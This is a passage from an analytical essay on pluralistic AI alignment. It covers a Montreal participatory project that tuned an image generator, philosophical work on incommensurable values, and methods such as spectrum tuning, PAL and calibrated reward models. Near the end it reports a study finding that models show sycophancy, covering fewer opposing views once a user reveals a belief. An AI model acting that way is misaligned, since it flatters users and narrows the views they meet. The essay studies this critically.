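Mushkani illustrates the idea with three urban projects, all Mushkani's own work, and presents them as examples rather than independent tests. The most detailed project tried to do participation well. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations in Montreal to adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to local ideas of an inclusive public space.

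In six workshops, 28 participants described their reactions to pictures of existing public spaces, which produced 634 concepts. Merging similar concepts left 35 criteria, which participants ranked and refined into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

Eighteen people then compared pairs of generated images. For each pair, the platform picked three of the six criteria at random. On each criterion, the participant moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. The dataset contains 37,710 comparisons, 35,510 for training and the rest for testing.

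The training method, direct preference optimisation, needs one preferred image per pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across each person's judgements on different criteria, not across residents. Suppose a participant finds the left image slightly better for comfort and for invitingness, by 0.1 each on a scale up to 1, and the right image much better for accessibility, by 0.9. The left image wins by two criteria to one, although her average rating favours the right by 0.23. If the right image shows a ramp and the left one shows steps, a wheelchair user's ratings could train the model to draw steps.

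The researchers also left neutral ratings out of the training. Participants found inclusivity especially subjective and often rated it neutral, so it influenced the model less than comfort did. The trained model drew clearer paths and more seating, but it did not reliably include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

When participants compared images from the preference-trained model and the original model, they preferred the trained model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Preference training therefore helped in most cases where people had a preference. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) interprets the neutral ratings as a sign of contested values that call for deliberation. Some may be, but others may only mean that the two images looked much the same.

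Participants had no slider for the memories people attach to a place, and they could not have rated them anyway, because the images showed places that do not exist. They could judge whether a bench looked comfortable, but not whether anyone's father had sat there.

This is only a partial case of flattening by Mushkani's conditions. The meanings were contested, and training reduced them to one preferred image. But the dataset still contains the neutral ratings and the separate judgements on each criterion, and the participants settled on the six criteria. It is less clear that they had any authority over the later steps, such as the vote across criteria, or that they can have the scheme revised now.

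One of Mushkani's other two projects trained a model on 12 people's ratings of 60 locations and applied it to about 45,000 street images. Participants associated inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, among other things, but a model given only images can end up rating how attractive a place looks instead. The other project tested seven models against 12 people's descriptions of 100 urban scenes. On some questions, the people agreed with one another less than they would have by chance, so a single "correct" label for each scene would have hidden their disagreement.

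### Values without a common scale

Missing categories would matter less if all values could be converted into one another. The resident's memories would then be worth a certain amount of comfort, and the council could compensate her with softer benches.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin traced a long tradition of thinking that the aims of all rational people must fit into one harmonious pattern, so that any conflict comes from somebody's failure to reason. If that were true, disagreement about a street would be a kind of mistake, and averaging it away would lose nothing of value. Berlin doubted this idea and thought it dangerous, because a ruler who believes it can dismiss and suppress dissent as irrational.

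Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. People may still be able to compare them. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. When neither option is better and they are not equally good either, Chang calls them "on a par".

To show that such cases exist, Chang imagines someone who finds neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier, but who likes the pie better with whipped cream. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty to this person, adding cream would make the pie tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still find neither tastier, in which case the two were never equal.

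Suppose a resident compares a street with safer crossings (A) and one that keeps its old benches (B), and finds neither better overall. Brighter lamps would improve the first street (A+), but she still finds neither A+ nor B better. A reward model cannot represent this, because it gives each option one score. If A and B have equal scores and A+ scores higher than A, then A+ must also score higher than B.

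Suppose she chooses A+ over A 90% of the time, and chooses at random when either is paired with B. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A. The reward model then predicts that she will choose A+ over B 64% of the time, although she has no such preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to produce either, the trained model would be more than 300 times as likely to produce A+ as B. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang calls such forced rankings a distortion of values.

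One could object that the resident simply doesn't know enough about the two streets. Chang replies that people can hardly be ignorant of what tastes better to them, which works for desserts but is weaker for streets, where accident figures might change the resident's mind. Researchers could still use Chang's argument to investigate Montreal's neutral ratings, by noticeably improving one image and asking again. Someone who had found the two images equal should now prefer the improved one, but someone who had found them on a par might still be neutral.

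The council has to build one street, whether or not the values share a scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system that keeps several values separate has the same problem. Whenever it acts, it must weight the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and refer those to people. A decision is still possible when values are incommensurable, but preference data alone may not settle it, so it matters who decides.

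### Negotiated standards

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it shows only that one option ranks above another. People form preferences from richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, and a ranking does not record which ones they used.

They add that raters in preference training usually judge how well an answer meets a standard somebody else selected, such as harmlessness or following instructions, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their choices are evidence of how to apply that standard. A million raters could agree on which answers are more helpful without having had any say in whether helpfulness should be the goal.

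Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the people affected to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. Negotiation can protect interests that a simple count of preferences would override. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, their preferences favour building it, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people who fail to agree can use separate systems, as long as these do little harm to others. They also suggest following the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This takes less effort than real negotiation, but it loses much of the advantage of negotiating, because whoever works out the hypothetical agreement decides for people who never took part.

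Berlin thought that people care who sets a standard even when the standard is good, because they want others to recognise them as having a will of their own and resent being treated as "a statistical unit". He also observed that people sometimes accept worse government from members of their own group to get this recognition. Control over the categories may therefore be worth having for its own sake, but it does not guarantee better categories.

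Kasirzadeh's *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) distinguishes first-order choices, such as what counts as a value and how to measure it, from second-order choices about who has the authority to settle such matters and by what process. In a 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh said that developers mostly leave their assumptions about legitimacy implicit and give little justification for choosing one approach over another. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, for example, members of the public supplied rankings, but OpenAI decided what to change.

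Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides a system built around one set of values. Kasirzadeh also argues that no single version of pluralism is correct and that insisting on one would contradict pluralism itself, so imposing one on everyone is not the remedy. That presumably applies to Mushkani's version too. Some communities may prefer to leave the categories to elders, experts or elected officials instead of attending workshops.

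### Disagreements that may not deserve preserving

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) have the opposite worry, that AI systems might represent people's values too faithfully. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that matched local opinion would endorse physical punishment wherever that belief is common, despite the harm to children.

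One proposal would require every AI system to meet a minimum standard of competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this minimum, systems would adapt to local conventions, such as date formats, and present the range of reasonable views on real trade-offs, such as the one between growth and conservation. Its proponents also criticise negotiated standards, because negotiators with harmful values may write those values into the agreement.

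Some of their evidence concerns what people observe, not what they value. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through personal connections was common, but this does not mean they approved of it. A more relevant finding is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe was never justifiable.

The floor also seems to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. Someone could advocate caste segregation without lying or getting a fact wrong. Requiring lawfulness adds little, because they use the word to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, which can be true of a cruel rule. Excluding such views requires a further commitment, such as equal rights.

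Mushkani makes that commitment by refusing to accommodate schemes that deny other people equal standing. For instance, if some residents feel unsafe whenever they see members of a marginalised group, a model of public space should not adopt their idea of safety. But Mushkani wants whoever excludes such a scheme to do so publicly, give reasons and allow appeals.

Kazeev and Phan's floor would not solve the problem of the benches. A council could count sitters accurately, report the count honestly and break no law, and still call the resident's bench "underused". Kazeev and Phan treat the choice of a contested goal as a legitimate trade-off, so their floor does not settle who defines a good bench.

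### In defence of counting choices

Defenders of preference data can fairly reply that every system needs categories. Participants in the Montreal project's pilot struggled to rate even six criteria at once, so the platform later showed three, and nobody could have rated 634. Participants also helped reduce the list, so engineers didn't simply impose a scheme on the community.

People who compare chatbot answers may also have more freedom than the participants in Montreal did. Unless their instructions specify a standard, they can judge a whole answer by whatever matters to them, including its framing. If enough of them reject answers that treat a street mainly as a safety problem, the reward model will score such answers lower, even though nobody has named the category. This gives them influence over the categories, but only when another answer frames the street differently. A rejection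 also doesn't show whether the person disliked the framing, the length or the tone.

Written reasons can make this clear, and can also name a category that every answer left out. But someone still has to sort thousands of these comments, which also requires categories. The comments give people a say over the categories only if someone is required to respond to them.

Giving people control over the categories also raises the question of which people. In Montreal, a city of about 2 million, 28 participants produced the initial concepts and 18 compared the images. The researchers had contacted 100 organisations and worked with 30. People with little free time, or no connection to a community organisation, were probably less likely to take part.

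Two participants who joined after the workshops showed no clear preference for the trained model, while most of the others favoured it to some extent. Two people are far too few to support a conclusion, but we would expect this difference if the criteria mainly suited the people who helped write them.

A large survey such as Zhang and colleagues' can reach many more people, but it can hardly let each of them help write the questions. A developer could have a small group propose categories and then invite everyone else to object. Someone would still need the authority to act on the objections, and for a commercial chatbot that is usually the company that makes it.

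## Which methods keep disagreement in view, and how well do they work?

Whoever controls a chatbot's categories must also decide what it should do when people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews the research up to October 2026 and illustrates the options with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented example, 50% of people want many more of these streets, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access for cars.

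### One question answered in three ways

A chatbot with Overton pluralism would present all three positions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. This form suits advice because it encourages people to weigh several views before they decide. Its main danger is false balance, in which a poorly supported view looks as strong as a well-supported one.

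Under steerable pluralism, the chatbot answers from the perspective it is instructed to take. If a user asked it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would do so throughout and might argue for exemptions. Somebody has to decide which perspectives users may request, and a broad label such as "disabled residents" can produce a stereotype instead of a view those residents hold.

Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot would give one position at a time, in a 50/30/20 ratio across many conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey. But a resident who asks once has a one-in-five chance of hearing only the case for cars, and the chatbot would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

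A system can therefore succeed at one kind of pluralism and fail at another, since giving everyone the same balanced summary would not match the 50/30/20 split. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found a similar mismatch in real models, which gave balanced answers to contested questions and could argue either side on request, but took definite positions when asked to judge. For example, they favoured watching sports on television because it is convenient.

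Even a model that matches a population's overall opinion perfectly can be wrong about the groups within it. Suppose 80% of younger residents and 20% of older ones want more car-free streets, and the two groups are equal in size. A model that reversed these figures would still get the overall 50% right. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that a model with a small average error can omit a whole view. If residents split 70/20/10 and the model answers 70/30/0, it misplaces only a tenth of the probability but leaves out a view held by one resident in ten.

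### How many views does one answer cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured Overton pluralism by asking 1,208 Americans whether they felt represented by the models' answers. They gave each person three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar topics. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements.

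The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with distinct viewpoints. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average, and its score was the share of viewpoints it covered. On gun control, they found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two would score 0.33. A second score weighted each viewpoint by the size of its group, so if those two groups made up 61% and 5% of participants, the answer would score 0.66.

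The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so the models typically covered a little over two. On the weighted score, they averaged 0.48. Only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.524, the score for an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

These scores probably understate how many views the answers mentioned, because an answer that gives six views a paragraph each may leave all six groups feeling only partly represented. The researchers also note that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. The score does not penalise an answer for adding views that nobody holds, and Wu and Bodhwani argue that a good test has to check for this too. But because participants wrote their own statements, they could raise considerations the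 researchers had not thought of, which a multiple-choice survey would not allow.

Repeating such a study for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. However, they replaced human ratings with predictions for only one model at a time, so the other seven scores in each comparison still came mostly from people. Ranking all eight models by their listed predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in the predictions but seventh in the human ratings. Automated scores therefore seem a poor substitute for asking people, at least when models' scores are this close.

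### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest method to use is verbalised sampling, which needs no training. The researchers who measured typicality bias proposed it, and it involves asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. The prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) asks for a set number of responses, each with its estimated probability, sampled at random from "the full distribution". Asking for a list can bring out less typical answers, because a request for the single best answer favours the most typical one.

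Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, not from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared several prompt wordings on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain request for many answers reached 92.8% coverage, and the original verbalised-sampling prompt reached 77.6%. With Llama 8B, the figures were closer, at 92.4% and 89.3%.

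The extra variety can also lower quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested verbalised sampling with four current models and found that it gave more varied answers than the paper's own method, in which a second model first writes several starting points. But compared with normal answers, scores from an AI judge fell from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4 and from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano. Combining the two methods did best on every measure that included both diversity and quality.

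The probabilities need caution because a model's estimate of how likely it is to give an answer doesn't measure how many people agree with that answer. Models may also be unable to follow a distribution that they can state correctly, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) indicates. One of the paper's prompts for correcting the problem includes the statement that the model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Similarly, a chatbot might report that residents split 50/30/20 and still argue for car-free streets nearly every time.

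### Training on the whole spread of answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individuals' ratings, poems and random draws. Each training example contained a description of the task, then many answers in random order. The model had to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it.

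This rewards a model for matching a split. Suppose 60% of answers to a question are about safety and 40% about memory, and the model predicts safety with probability $q$. Its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q$ is 0.6. The penalty is then 0.67, compared with 1.58 for a model that predicts safety 98% of the time. Ordinary preference training could turn the same 60/40 split into 98/2.

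The researchers trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 8 to 14 billion parameters and compared them with the companies' pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The table gives averages across the three families. The distance is 0 when a model's answers match the target distribution exactly. The last column counts distinct valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks with many solutions.

| Version | Distance from target distribution | Distinct valid answers |
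|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 0.069 | 36.7 |

Spectrum-tuned models matched people better than the pretrained models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, with no clear difference in 10 and a worse match in one. The instruction-tuned models did worse than the pretrained ones on all seven datasets. The pretrained models matched people fairly well when they gave a valid answer, but they put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after spectrum tuning.

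The study also tested a form of steering in which a model sees some of a person's answers and predicts the next one. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, many of them on tasks of this kind, and raised it in 7. Spectrum tuning mostly restored the pretrained model's ability but did not improve much on it.

These models are not ready to replace chatbots, because they did worse than the instruction-tuned versions on standard ability tests and often ignored requests such as "in five words". Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and covering the full range of answers may conflict so strongly that developers will need separate models. The survey tasks also had fixed options, so even a perfect match would not show what else people would have proposed.

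### A reward model for each person

Another approach keeps preference training but drops the single score. Developers could train one reward model per demographic group, but people within a group also disagree. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from individuals. Their method learns a small number $K$ of prototypes, each with its own way of scoring answers, and treats every person as a mixture of them. In the version that did best on text, person $i$ gives answer $y$ the score

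$$r_i(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,r_k(y),$$

where $r_k$ is the score from prototype $k$ and the weights $w_{ik}$ add up to 1. If one prototype values safety and another memory, a resident might be 30% the first and 70% the second. Everyone's choices help to train the prototypes, so a new user needs to make only enough choices to estimate a few weights.

On a set of Reddit summaries, the method predicted 92.8% of choices by people in the training data and 91.6% of choices by new people, using 10 comparisons from each. An earlier personalised method predicted 91% of choices by people in its training data but only 55% by new people, hardly better than guessing.

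The test was easier than it sounds because the dataset's creators had defined preferences by length, so that a majority always preferred longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. In a large dataset of real choices between images, Chen and colleagues found so little difference between people that a single prototype could beat the best existing model. They suspect that the strict instructions given to raters had removed much of the disagreement. To create disagreement, they tinted images red or blue and assigned one group to each colour. Their method then predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single shared model.

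PAL can therefore recover simple differences that researchers have built into the data, but it is much less clear whether it captures real disagreements about values. Its developers also acknowledge that it will not work for someone whose preferences fall outside every mixture of the learned prototypes. If no prototype gives weight to memory, the method won't represent a resident who does, however many questions she answers.

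*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets the strength of preferences vary across comparisons, without labelling people or groups. On PRISM, it fitted the choices of demographic subgroups better on average than ordinary direct preference optimisation did. But it infers strength from the pattern of choices, so it cannot confirm that people care more about the choices it treats as strong. The models tested were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

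### A set of reward models that disagree as people do

A developer may not know who made which choice. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) therefore train several reward models whose disagreements mirror those in the data. For every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of residents prefer the answer about safety to the one about memory, three of five equally weighted reward models should score it higher and two should score it lower. The developer can then train one chatbot on each reward model. Even if each chatbot learns to give only the answer its reward model scores higher, the set still divides 60/40.

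This would solve the problem in the earlier example, where a pooled reward model put memory first although 55 residents ranked safety first and only 45 ranked memory first. Only the true mixture of rankings matches all three pairwise votes, so a calibrated set would recover both groups without knowing which residents belonged to each.

Pairwise votes are usually consistent with more than one set of rankings. Suppose half the residents of one town rank safety first, memory second and parking third, and the other half rank parking first, memory second and safety third. In a second town, half rank memory first, safety second and parking third, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pairwise vote in both towns is split 50/50, yet memory is nobody's favourite in the first town and the favourite of half the residents in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit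 and say that developers would have to collect full rankings, or choices from sets of more than two options, to overcome it.

The number of reward models needed provably grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error one will accept. Another proof shows that developers can remove extreme reward models, those that disagree with most people most of the time, without losing much accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set can take an impractical amount of computing, so the practical method adds one reward model at a time, each trained on the errors that remain.

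On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the observed splits better than any single model that always picks one answer. This comparison favors the method. If 60% of people prefer the safer answer, a single model that always picks it has a squared error of $0.4^2$, or 0.16. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict the 60% exactly, and its prediction is wrong only when training exaggerates that probability. One of the four datasets used scores from AI models instead of human choices. The reward models ranked answers differently from one another, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on each.

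A developer with several chatbots can show users all the answers, let them choose one, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. Shapira, Xiong and Singh's *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* describes another option, a small portfolio of models that each do well under a different rule for combining preferences, such as protecting whoever is worst served. People could then compare the results of each rule before choosing one. However, a model that protects the worst-served group may still express only one view, so it may be fairer without being more plural.

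### Whose disagreement have researchers studied?

Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and closely related topics. Only 29 tested a specific kind of pluralism against evidence from a specific group of people, and some of these appear in the table more than once.

| Kind of pluralism | One whole population | Countries or regions | Social groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
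| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The review found a fair amount of work on whether models can imitate Jordanians or older women, but none on whether an answer covers the range of views within such a group. A chatbot could learn the most common opinion among wheelchair users about car-free streets without learning that some of them disagree. To fill this gap, Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several groups the same question and recording which views each group considers defensible.

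The zero for steering towards a whole population matters less, because people usually steer a model towards part of a population. The table also depends on one coder's judgement, and its counts cover only the works the reviewers found.

### Public input to written rules

The methods described so far change how a model learns from choices, but companies can also ask the public to help write the principles it follows. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The organisers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, which excluded the most divisive ones.

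An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own. The clearest effect on a released product was small. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, nobody directly tested whether the public's principles made a model represent more views.

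OpenAI's collective alignment exercise in 2025 changed more of the company's text, but it also worked from preferences that participants had in common. Both companies therefore collected conflicting opinions but mostly wrote down what people agreed on. That is a sensible way to choose a common rule, but as Wu and Bodhwani warn, a collective constitution does not necessarily preserve the range of opinions behind it.

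In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to give balanced accounts of contested questions. It also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. In its 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI asked for fair descriptions of the significant views on a disputed topic. Both companies commit mainly to Overton pluralism, and they still decide which views count as significant. Stating this aim also does not guarantee that their models achieve it. Two of the eight models in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study came from OpenAI after it had adopted a Model Spec, and they too covered only about two in five viewpoints.

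### Personalisation and a choice of models

If one chatbot cannot represent everyone, companies could give each user a chatbot suited to them, or users could choose among many. PAL's results suggest that a system can learn some individual tastes from a few of a user's choices. But predicting which answer a user will pick does not show that the system serves that user better over time. Tests with fixed questions also cannot show whether users discover views they had not considered.

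Personalisation may also change the wrong thing. A chatbot can learn that a resident likes short answers and cares about comfort, yet still describe every street in terms of safety, accessibility, greenery and comfort. In the survey comparisons by Wedgwood and colleagues, naming the user's country moved most models' answers only slightly towards local opinion, so the defaults seem fairly hard to change even when a model has some information about the user.

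There is more direct evidence that people could stop meeting opposing views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' open-ended answers with the claims people made in real discussions. When a user revealed a belief, the models systematically covered fewer of the other claims. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A resident who mentions that she supports car-free streets may learn less about why a shopkeeper objects to them. The experiment did not test whether users' opinions narrow as a result.

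A choice of models helps only as far as the models differ. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* found that switching to another company's model added hardly any variety to lists of creative uses. *POW* (2025) set models tasks designed to draw out political positions indirectly, and found that some would express a wider range than others. But most seemed unable to argue for authoritarian left-wing positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal.

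Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging. When they counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was 0.687, compared with 0.41 for the best single model. Part of that increase may be luck, since each viewpoint had eight chances to cross the threshold. Readers would also have to consult all eight models on every question to get the pooled coverage. If they instead settle on the model that agrees with them, they see only the viewpoints that model covers, even though the pooled score is still 0.687.
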